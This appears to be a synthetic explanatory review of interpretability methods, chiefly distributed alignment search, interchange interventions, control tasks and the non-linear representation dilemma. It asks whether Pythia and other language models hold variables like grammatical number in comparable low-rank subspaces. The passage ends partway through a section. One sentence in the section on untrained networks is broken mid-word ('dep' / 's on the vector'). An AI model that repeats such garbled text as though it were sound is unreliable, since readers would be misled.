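# Do Different Language Models Hold the Same Causal Variables in the Same Kind of Subspace? Evidence across Families, Sizes and Training Checkpoints

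## What it means to find a variable in a subspace, and to find it again in another model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations. Nobody decides by hand what the activations stand for. Mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is the attempt to relate activations to what the model does.

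One method in mechanistic interpretability looks for a subspace, which is a few directions within a model's activations that carry a single piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers test a subspace by swapping its contents between two inputs and checking whether the output changes to match. Each such result concerns one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model extends to another. This gap matters because there are far more models than researchers can analyze individually.

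### The residual stream and one sentence about senators

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream, and its length, the model's width, is the same at every layer. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each token's vector separately.

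*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on English grammar, treats the residual stream as a bottleneck. Any information from the input that affects the output must be present in some token's residual stream at every layer. In one example from the benchmark, a competent model prefers "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". The noun next to the verb is plural in both cases, so a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would get the first sentence wrong.

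A small causal model can solve this task by setting a variable, Number, to singular or plural based on the subject, then picking the verb from Number alone. Number is a causal variable, meaning a quantity in a simple model of the task whose value should determine the output. The hypothesis to test is that something inside the language model has the same causal role as Number.

As Arora and colleagues point out, a classifier can accurately read singular or plural off a model's activations without the model drawing the same distinction in its later computations. An interchange intervention tests directly whether the model uses the distinction. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, the source, and stores part of its internal state, then runs it on another sentence, the base, and overwrites the same part with the stored values before the remaining layers run. If the base is "The author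 near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", overwriting a part that carries Number should change the predicted verb from "is" to "are".

The crudest intervention overwrites the whole residual stream at a token. If the verb flips, grammatical number is somewhere in that vector, but the test doesn't separate it from everything else the vector holds. Overwriting a few individual units is more targeted but can mislead, as a toy network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees: h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. It answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs.

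Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer from false to true. Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still below 1.8, so the answer stays false. The network does have a variable for its first input, but it lies along a slanted direction across both units, so a researcher who copied only h₁ might conclude that there is none. If we undo the rotation, swap in the source's first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes true.

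### Exchanging one direction, or several

Call the residual-stream vector from the base run b, the one from the source run s, and let a be a direction of length one. The one-dimensional interchange intervention replaces b with

b + ((s·a) − (b·a))a

where the dot product s·a measures how far s extends along a. The formula removes the base's amount of a and puts in the source's.

In two dimensions, let b = (2, 1), s = (0, 3) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and s·a = 0 + 2.4 = 2.4. The difference is 0.4, so the new vector is b + 0.4a = (2, 1) + (0.24, 0.32) = (2.24, 1.32). Both coordinates have changed, but only the component along a is different. It is now 2.4, the source's value. The component along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to a, is still 1.0, as it was for b. The source's component in that direction, −1.8, has no effect on the new vector.

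A variable may need more than one direction. Put k directions, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, into the columns of a matrix A. The intervention becomes

b + AAᵀ(s − b)

and with a single column this is the formula above. The number k is the rank of the subspace. At rank 2 the little example would swap everything and return s itself, (0, 3). In a real model with a width of 2,048, rank 1 exchanges one part in 2,048 of the available dimensions. Any other set of perpendicular unit directions that spans the same subspace gives the same result, so the individual columns have no meaning of their own.

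Geiger and colleagues write the same operation as rotating the whole vector, exchanging the chosen coordinates, and rotating back. The function applied before the exchange is the alignment map. Their definition allows this map to be any invertible function, though in practice they use only rotations.

### How the search finds the direction

The formula needs a direction, and a layer thousands of dimensions wide offers no obvious candidate. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns one by gradient descent. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, it goes like this:

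1. Pick a site, meaning a layer and a token, and a rank. They use the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of each region of the sentence, and rank 1.
2. Generate 200 pairs of sentences that differ only in the variable of interest. Use each pair in both directions, which makes 400 training examples.
3. Start with a random direction a.
4. Run the model on the source and keep its vector at the site. Run the model on the base, apply the formula there, and let the later layers continue from the altered vector.
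5. Look at the probability that the model now gives to the verb the causal model predicts. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability: 2.30 if "are" has a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 if it has 0.8.
6. Change a slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of the language model stay frozen throughout. Repeat for 100 steps with four examples at a time.
7. Test the finished direction on 100 examples with no sentence from the training set.

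The training procedure has hardly changed since. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) trains one-dimensional subspaces with the same batch size and number of steps, at every layer and sentence position of four models.

Researchers must choose the site and the rank before running DAS, although later variants learn the rank. A model with 16 layers has 80 sites for a five-word prompt, and each needs its own search. The search can also change the output of an untrained network or produce arbitrary labels, so its raw scores need a control before they count as evidence.

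A subspace that passes the test may still hold something other than the variable the researcher had in mind. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another, and found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "this word entails that word". A second search inside the subspace split it almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other. Later layers could work out the entailment relation from the two words. In a small network that judged whether pairs of objects were equal, a subspace passed the first test equally well, but the same second search did no better than chance, so that subspace seems to have stored the relation itself.

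### Two ways of scoring an exchange

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the language model gives the output that the causal model predicts. If 87 of 100 interventions produce the predicted verb, IIA is 0.87.

The IIA score that counts as poor depends on the pairs. In the senator sentences the verb should flip every time, so an exchange that does nothing scores 0. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the model Alpaca on a yes-or-no task. With a random rotation in place of a learned one, IIA was already about 0.50 for some of the paper's causal models and about 0.60 for others, because base and source often called for the same answer. A model's accuracy on the task also sets a rough ceiling, since IIA rarely rises above it. Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly without any exchange. An IIA near the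 ceiling for a model that is bad at the task may therefore be well below the ceiling for a better one.

The log odds-ratio measures how far the intervention moved the model's preference between the two verbs. It is the natural logarithm of the product of two odds, those of the original verb over the counterfactual verb before the intervention and those of the counterfactual verb over the original one after it. A value of zero means the intervention had no effect. If the original verb "is" has a probability of 0.6 and the counterfactual verb "are" 0.1 before the intervention, and 0.2 and 0.4 afterwards, the product is (0.6/0.1) × (0.4/0.2) = 12, and its logarithm is about 2.48.

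The two scores can give conflicting results. Suppose an intervention changes a model's probabilities from 0.9 for "is" and 0.01 for "are" to 0.3 and 0.2. The log odds-ratio is ln 60, about 4.1, which is a large effect, but IIA counts a failure because "is" is still more likely. If the probabilities instead go from 0.30 for "is" and 0.25 for "are" to 0.25 and 0.30, the log odds-ratio is only 0.36, but IIA counts a success. This complicates comparisons across sizes, because a model that starts with higher odds for its original answer needs a larger shift to count as a success.

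The summary figures also depend on how researchers average the score. Arora and colleagues take the best region at each layer and then average over layers, while Boguraev and colleagues take the best layer at each position. Both report "odds", but their summary figures are not directly comparable.

### The Pythia models

Much of the evidence comes from one family of language models, Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released specifically for studying how models change with size and training. The main suite has models of eight sizes.

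| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 |

The number in each model's name is its approximate parameter count, in millions or billions. There are also two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters and widths of 128 and 256, which Arora and colleagues include.

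Every model in the suite was trained on the same text in the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model, each a copy of the weights at one step. Eleven are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step. For comparison, Biderman and colleagues count one public checkpoint per model in the GPT-2 family, at least two in OPT and at least eight in BLOOM.

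If the 410M and 1B Pythia models differ at step 1,000, different training text cannot be the reason, since both were trained on the same 2.1 billion tokens up to that point. Other things do vary with size, such as the learning rate, which is lower for the larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, chose Pythia because no other suite offered checkpoints over such a range of sizes and training configurations. Some of the smaller models were also trained several times from different random seeds, and Trott uses nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models.

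The shared text is also a weakness, because eight models that agree after training on the same text might have disagreed after training on different texts. Arora and colleagues say that other training data may lead to other mechanisms. Evidence on this has to come from other families, chiefly GPT-2 from OpenAI, Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The Pythia models are also small and weak by the standards of 2026.

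### Five things that "the same variable" can mean

Suppose DAS finds a subspace for the subject's grammatical number in each of two models. The subspaces can't be literally the same, because the models' vectors may differ in length, and even if they don't, the 300th coordinate in one model has no fixed relation to the 300th in the other. They can be the same only in a looser sense, and there are several to choose from. According to *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of program code, researchers have mostly treated sameness across models as a single yes-or-no question. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms might correspond: in function, position, timing during training, relation to other components, and geometric configuration. For variables in subspaces, a slightly different list is more useful because it has to include rank.

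The least demanding reading is that the variable can be found somewhere in both models. Each model has a subspace that, when exchanged, turns "is" into "are", with a much larger effect than the search achieves on a control. Trott's minimal standard is likewise that the components meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in each model.

On a stronger reading, the variable must also lie in a similar place in both models. Layer numbers are unsuitable for this comparison because models differ in how many layers they have. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers, corrects for this. Layer 12 is at relative depth 0.5 in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, and 0.75 in Pythia 1B, which is larger but has 16. The token matters as much as the depth, so a statement like "grammatical number sits at relative depth 0.5" is incomplete unless it also names a token.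 Number enters the sentence at "authors" but has to reach "senators", the last token before the verb, where the model makes its prediction. Boguraev and colleagues find this kind of movement in their models, where early layers carry the information at early positions and late layers carry it at the final position.

Two models may also need subspaces of similar rank to hold the variable. If one direction is enough in the first model and the second needs 40, both hold the variable but hardly in the same kind of subspace. This comparison depends on whether rank is measured as a number of dimensions or as a fraction of the model's width. A rank of 4 is a thirty-second of the width of Pythia 14M and less than a thousandth of the width of Pythia 12B.

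Separately, the variable might appear in both models after a similar amount of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Step numbers are enough to compare models within Pythia. Batch sizes differ between families, so the number of tokens is the fair unit there, although the tokens themselves also differ.

The most demanding reading is that the variable plays the same role in both models' computations, with similar components writing and reading it and the same later steps using it. Two models could both store grammatical number in a single direction at middle depth, yet one might move it directly from the subject to the last token while the other moves it to "near" first. The BERT case is another example, because a subspace that stores a relation and one that stores the two related words can pass the same exchange test even though later layers must process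 them differently.

Models can be alike in one respect without being alike in others. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token and found that, across Pythia models and random seeds, they developed very consistently during training, but their positions in the network varied much more.

### Universality and low-rank encoding

Such findings bear on two general claims. The first is universality, the claim that separately trained models come to hold the same variables or mechanisms. It goes back to Chris Olah and colleagues, who proposed in 2020 that networks trained on similar data converge on similar circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task). *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that this version lacks an operational specification and proposes one, in which two models have the same features if some rotation lines up the directions of one with those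 of the other. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models share algorithms but represent things differently, from strong universality.

Finding the variable in both models is fairly weak evidence for universality. By the bottleneck argument, any model that reliably chooses the right verb must carry the subject's number somewhere at every layer, so two models that are good at the task almost certainly both have it, and a powerful enough search will find it. Similar depth, rank, timing and role are more informative because good behaviour does not guarantee them. It would be evidence against universality if competent models held the variable at quite different depths, or reached the verb by different routes, with no pattern in how they differed.

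The second claim is that a model encodes each variable it uses in few dimensions compared with the width of the layer. "Low-rank encoding hypothesis" is a working label for this claim, not an established term. It is related to the better-known linear representation hypothesis, which Arora and colleagues state as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's activations. That hypothesis doesn't specify the size of the subspace, so a variable could satisfy it and still take up half the layer's dimensions.

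*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction to change the output, shows that the direction has an effect but not how many other directions the mechanism uses. Successful steering is therefore not evidence for low rank. Running DAS at several ranks to find where the effect stops growing does give a bound on the rank. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) did this for a variable that selects which of several described situations a question refers to. Four or fewer dimensions were enough for full control in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, and the Pythia model is 2,560 dimensions wide. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. A variable that responded to swapping the whole vector, but not to swapping any small part of it, would count against the hypothesis.

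Such bounds can be no tighter than the smallest rank tested. The smallest subspace that Geiger and colleagues tested in BERT had 64 dimensions and gave a perfect score for word entailment, so it is unknown whether three would have been enough. If a study tests only rank 1, a success shows that one direction is enough to control the output, but the model may hold further copies of the variable elsewhere. A failure does not show how many directions would have been needed.

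The number of values a variable can take also matters. Grammatical number has two, singular and plural, and two points always lie on a line, so we should expect it to need roughly one dimension if the shift from singular to plural is much the same for every noun. Arora and colleagues give a version of this argument for using rank 1. A variable with many values, such as a name or a day of the week, is a harder test of the hypothesis.

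Either of the two claims can also be false while the other is true. Models might all use only a few dimensions per variable but encode different variables, or they might share a variable that each model encodes across hundreds of dimensions.

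## What untrained networks and arbitrary labels show about the search

Finding a subspace for grammatical number in twenty out of twenty models would mean little if DAS also found one in networks that have no such variable. Researchers have tried DAS in two situations where it should find nothing, and it had some success in both. One used trained models with meaningless target answers, and the other used untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

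### Answers replaced by "dog" and "give"

Arora and colleagues paired every task in their benchmark with a control task that keeps the same inputs but assigns arbitrary answers. In the gender agreement task, for example, the model should continue a sentence with "he" or "she". The control replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". The sentences still fall into the same two classes, but DAS must now find a direction that switches the model's output between "dog" and "give" when its value is swapped between sentences. No model has learned such a rule, so any effect comes from the power of the search.

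The idea of testing with arbitrary labels comes from research on probes, which are classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on labels it could only memorise. Wu and colleagues later tested a variant of DAS with irrelevant answer tokens and still found a substantial effect.

Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task, at the same layer and token. In Pythia 1B, DAS has an average log odds-ratio of 10.74 on the real tasks but a selectivity of only 3.34, so at the sites where it does best on the real tasks, its effect on the control task's arbitrary answers averages at least 7.4. A random direction scores 0.03 on the real tasks, so the effect comes from the optimisation rather than luck.

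The weight vector of a linear probe can also serve as the direction to exchange. In the same model, it has a much smaller effect, 3.66, but a higher selectivity, 4.24. The selectivity can exceed the effect only if the probe's direction sometimes pushes "dog" and "give" the wrong way. This is plausible because a probe is trained to tell the two classes apart, not on how an exchange changes the output. DAS is trained on the output itself, and Arora and colleagues conclude that this explains much of its advantage.

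Selectivity is a harsh measure, though, because the control task breaks the link between the classes and the right answers but leaves the classes in place. If a model keeps track of gender, the search has a clean signal that it can attach to "dog" and "give". A high control score therefore makes the raw effect poor evidence that the model uses the variable to choose its answer, but it doesn't show that the variable is absent.

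Untrained networks remove this ambiguity because they have learned nothing. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on checkpoints of Pythia 1B for two grammatical tasks and found some effect at every checkpoint, including the one saved before training began.

### How one direction can manage it

Let Δ = s − b be the difference between the source and base vectors. Let w be the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the log odds of the counterfactual answer fastest and whose length gives the rate. For small changes, exchanging the whole vector has the effect Δ·w, and exchanging only the direction a has the effect

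(a·Δ)(a·w)

For the effect to be large, the two vectors must differ substantially along a, and the later layers must respond strongly to movement along a. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the best choice of a lies halfway between them, and its effect is |Δ||w|(1 + cos θ)/2, compared with |Δ||w| cos θ for the whole vector. This is the simplest case, with a single pair of inputs, of the analysis in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026).

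When Δ and w are perpendicular, the whole vector has no effect, but the direction halfway between them still has an effect of |Δ||w|/2. Two unrelated directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this is roughly what happens with arbitrary answers or random weights. The search requires only that different inputs produce different vectors and that the output dep

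s on the vector, and an untrained network meets both conditions.

The same direction has to work for every pair, so the differences also need something in common. This is easier in a benchmark built from templates, because new test sentences can reuse words from the training sentences. A direction that works for those words in training will still work on the test sentences.

A direction of this kind joins two ingredients that the network itself keeps apart. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the result an interpretability illusion, and they illustrate it with a network of three hidden units:

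- h₁ copies the input x but has no connection to the output.
- h₂ has a connection to the output, with weight 2, but receives nothing from the input and is always 0.
- h₃ copies x and passes it on with weight 1, so it does all the work.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 3, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), and the outputs are 1 and 3. The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is a = (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the source's component along it is 1.41 larger than the base's. Replacing the base's component with the source's therefore adds 1.41a = (1, 1, 0) to the base state. The new state is (2, 1, 1), and its output is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as the source's.

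Exchanging h₃ alone gives the same output. The direction a would therefore pass an interchange test for carrying x, although it leaves out h₃, the only unit through which x reaches the output. In the exchange along a, information from h₁ affects the output through h₂, a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary input. Copying both h₁ and h₂ completely gives the state (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, because the effect of −2 along the other direction in that plane, (0.71, −0.71, 0), cancels the effect of 2 along a.

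Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into a part that later computations can't read (here h₁) and a part that they can (here h₂), then exchanging only the readable part. An effect similar to the original would be evidence against an illusion. In the toy network, the effect disappears because h₂ is 0 in both runs. They also suggest measuring how much activations vary along each part over many inputs, because a readable part that hardly varies is dormant.

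Zhengxuan Wu and several co-authors, including Geiger, published a reply in 2024. Geiger also co-wrote the original paper. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reply as arguing that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a fundamental flaw, and that they depend on the definition of causality. This argument has some merit, because the toy direction qualifies if "x is encoded along a" means only that exchanging a changes the output as predicted.

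The reply helps less with comparisons between models, which are about what each network does with ordinary inputs. The toy network never sends x through h₂. Two models could each have a direction that passes the test through a dormant pathway without sharing any part of the mechanism they normally use.

### When a part does more than the whole

The toy network suggests a warning sign that is easy to check: a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole vector at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz find this pattern in published results. On CausalGym, the DAS score is typically two to three times the score from exchanging the whole vector. In other researchers' work, a DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole vector scores 100%.

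They then tested where the excess comes from. At the last state before the output, exchanging the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so the amount by which a direction should move the answer is known. On film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS moved the answer 3.0 times that amount, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 over six small models. In the formula for a single pair, a ratio of 3 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees between Δ and w.

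The usual training loss for DAS keeps falling as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with a loss whose target is the effect of the whole input, and changed nothing else. Across fourteen models, the effects of the learned directions fell from far above that target to close to it. Such a heavy dependence on the loss function suggests that the excess wasn't genuine. A genuine excess is possible in principle, since other contents of the vector may oppose the variable, and a direction that leaves them out would then have a larger effect than the whole vector.

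Inside the network, DAS had a larger effect than exchanging the whole vector at most sites, including sites where the whole-vector exchange had no significant effect. This complicates comparisons of relative depth, because a map of DAS scores over layers and tokens can show a variable at places through which the network doesn't pass it. IIA can hide the problem, because once an exchange has flipped the answer, a stronger effect doesn't change the score.

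### Any algorithm fits any network

The results so far concern linear maps. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, there is always an alignment map that makes any algorithm fit any network perfectly. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of finite strings of text.
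2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some state from which the later layers give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
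5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely map distinct inputs to distinct states, if numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail in theory, because the output layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite work suggesting that it usually holds in practice.

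The proof relies on a layer's vector space having uncountably many points while there are only countably many inputs, so the states that inputs produce leave almost all of the space empty. The map sends each of these states to a new vector in which each coordinate alone identifies the original state. This is possible because even one coordinate can take uncountably many values. The proof then assigns one coordinate to the variable.

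The intervention replaces that coordinate of the base's vector with the source's. In the mixed vector, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer after the intervention. The map must then send the mixed vector back to a network state from which the later layers give that answer. There are uncountably many such states, and the construction has used only countably many, so an unused one is always available. Repeating this for every mixture and every layer gives a perfect score.

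A map like this is an enormous lookup table. It identifies the two inputs, looks up the right answer and puts the network into a state that produces it. The network has to be able to produce each answer, but it doesn't need to compute the variable.

The assumption that the network can do the task matters for runs without an exchange, because the map cannot correct the output in those runs. When an exchange creates a new mixture, the map effectively determines the output. This suggests how a network that fails at a task could still score well on IIA, although the theorem doesn't cover such a network.

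### Reversible networks as maps

An existence proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, for which they used reversible residual networks. A layer of such a network splits a vector into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G can be any neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and then subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ recovers x₁, which undoes the step. Stacking more layers, or making F and G wider, gives a more powerful map that is still invertible.

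The first test used a small network with three layers of 16 units. The network takes four short vectors and outputs whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". IIA for the two equality variables dropped sharply at the third layer with linear maps, but not when the map was a reversible network. A researcher using linear maps would have concluded that the variables are available early and hard to reach later, while one using the more powerful map would have found them in every layer. Even when the small network's weights were random, the most complex map reached more than 80% IIA.

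The experiments on language models used indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The causal variable is the order of the names, meaning whether the giver is named first or second in the opening sentence. An exchange that changes the order should switch the answer to the other name.

Sutter and colleagues searched at the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They exchanged half of the layer's dimensions, 512 out of 1,024 in the 410M model, and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions. The rank-1 searches in CausalGym were much smaller.

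With random weights, all four models gave a perfect or nearly perfect IIA. The search also succeeded in the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less well than in the same models before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models late in training may compress their activations into a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract. Because an untrained network outscored a trained one, IIA under a map this powerful can't rank models by how well they implement the algorithm.

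The search was also unreliable. In the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly fell, in a run that would have lasted about 7,800 steps. The two smallest models needed higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the test on five other training runs of the 410M model. In one run, the model never learned IOI. In another, it learned the task but the search failed to find an alignment, probably because of poor settings for training the map. A failed search in one model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the variable.

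### How far the replies reach

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, as Sutter and colleagues themselves note. One of their experiments on the small equality network illustrates this. It tested an algorithm whose variable is a copy of the first input vector. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for this algorithm, but IIA stayed near 50%, chance level. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it stayed below about 55% even on the training data, apparently because the reversible network was too small to hold the lookup table.

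In the main IOI experiments on language models, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the two sets, the complex map no longer worked in the untrained 410M model. It still worked perfectly in the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The complex map's success on random weights seems to have depended on its being trained on the same names that appeared in the test.

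This largely answers the objection, since it restores the difference between a network with a mechanism and one without. It also shows that testing on new sentences isn't enough if they contain old words. But the evidence is thin, because the reported test covers only one task in the 410M model. The trained 31M and 70M models would be a more revealing case, since they have learned plenty about names but can't do IOI. If a complex map still succeeded there with new names, generalisation would distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, but not models that use the variable from models that don't.

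The other reply is to use only linear maps. This rules out the lookup-table construction, because an orthogonal map can only rotate the space and can't move individual states to arbitrary positions. In the IOI experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410M model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

The best support for this restriction comes from networks whose mechanism Sutter and colleagues chose. Their logical task has two equivalent solutions, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)", which use different intermediate variables. They trained one network to compute the first formula's variables at its second layer, and another to compute the second formula's. Linear maps gave almost perfect IIA for the formula each network used, and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the other one. With reversible networks as maps, both formulas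 scored almost perfectly in both networks. So linear maps can distinguish the mechanism a network uses from an equivalent one it doesn't, at least in small networks with a known linear encoding, although the distinction isn't sharp, since the wrong formula still scored as high as 0.75.

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't entirely remove the problem. The "dog" and "give" results came from a linear search of rank 1, as did the excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes reach a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can partly learn the task. The restriction also assumes part of what the comparison is meant to test. If one model encodes a variable linearly and another encodes it along a curve, a linear search may find it only in the first. The variable would then be counted as missing from the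 second model, when the real difference is in how the two models encode it.

Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others showing that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of the same network. If DAS finds a variable at a third of the depth in one model and at two thirds in another, each model might therefore also hold a usable copy at the other's depth. Searching every layer, rather than comparing only each model's best one, guards against concluding that the models hold the variable only at different depths.

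### What a comparison between models needs

Comparisons across models must at least use the same class of map, with similar ranks and amounts of training data. A linear result from one model isn't comparable to a non-linear result from another. Even with identical settings, the search isn't equally strong in every model, because a direction of length one has 127 free numbers in Pythia 14M and 4,095 in Pythia 6.9B. Each model therefore needs its own baseline.

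The test data should contain new words as well as new sentences. For IOI that means new names, and for subject-verb agreement, nouns absent from the search's training data.

The baseline should also involve a search. A random subspace is easy to test, but it measures only the effect of an arbitrary direction. Subtracting its score can leave the raw result almost unchanged, as the 0.03 in Pythia 1B shows. The concern is what optimisation can achieve, and training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model, or on a control task, tests this directly. Exchanging the whole vector is also useful because it requires no training and reveals directions that have a larger effect than the whole vector does.

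Studies should then report results as margins over the baseline. Suppose the search reaches an IIA of 0.90 in one model and 0.85 in another, while their untrained copies score 0.50 and 0.80. The margins are 0.40 and 0.05, so only the first result is much evidence of a learned variable, even though the two trained models score similarly. CausalGym comes fairly close to this standard. It uses rank 1 throughout, tests on separate sentences and reports a selectivity score for every model, although its test sentences can reuse training words.

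## Models of different sizes from one family

The Pythia models share their training text and differ mainly in size, so comparisons between them are unusually well controlled. The starting point is CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues.

### Twenty-nine tasks in nine models

CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 of which come from an older collection of grammar tests called SyntaxGym. Each task has a variable with two values and a choice between two next words. The tasks fall into five groups:

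- Agreement (4 tasks): "is" or "are" after "The guards behind the managers".
- Licensing (7 tasks): some words need a suitable word earlier in the sentence. A sentence that starts with "No consultant" can continue with "any" where one that starts with "The consultant" needs "some".
- Garden paths (6 tasks): "While the students dressed the comedian" invites the reading that the students dressed the comedian, and a comma after "dressed" rules it out.
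- Clause structure (4 tasks): "The lawyers lost the plans" can end there, but "While the lawyers lost the plans" needs another clause.
- Long-distance dependencies (8 tasks): "I know what the uncle grabbed" is complete, but "I know that the uncle grabbed" needs an object such as "him".

Arora and colleagues ran the rank-1 search on all 29 tasks in nine models, from 14M to 6.9B parameters. The table shows averages over the tasks. The effects are log odds-ratios, taken from the best region at each layer and averaged over layers. The last column shows the results of exchanging the whole residual-stream vector.

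| Model | Task accuracy | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity | Whole-vector effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 31M | 0.74 | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.22 | 2.63 | 2.44 |
| 70M | 0.77 | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| 160M | 0.82 | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 410M | 0.86 | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 4.16 |
| 1B | 0.86 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
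| 1.4B | 0.88 | 9.58 | 2.99 | 3.48 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| 2.8B | 0.88 | 8.88 | 2.57 | 3.72 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| 6.9B | 0.89 | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 4.20 |

Accuracy, the probe's effect and the whole-vector effect change mostly below 410M parameters. They hardly change between the 410M model and the largest, which has about seventeen times as many parameters. One direction is enough for a large effect at every size. This fits the low-rank hypothesis but, given the results on arbitrary labels, isn't strong support for it.

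The search was less well controlled than the models. Arora and colleagues chose its learning rate by testing only the three smallest models. At a fifth of that rate, the effect falls from 3.91 to 1.63 in the 14M model and from 7.55 to 5.57 in the 70M model. If a different rate would work better for the 6.9B model, its score in the table is too low by an unknown amount. The models from 1B upwards also ran at lower numerical precision than the smaller ones.

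### Why effect and selectivity part ways

DAS selectivity peaks at 410M and then declines, and it is lower at 6.9B than at 31M. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model with 89% accuracy holds grammatical variables less distinctly than a model with 74%. The probe results differ, with a selectivity of 4.20 at 410M and 3.79 at 6.9B.

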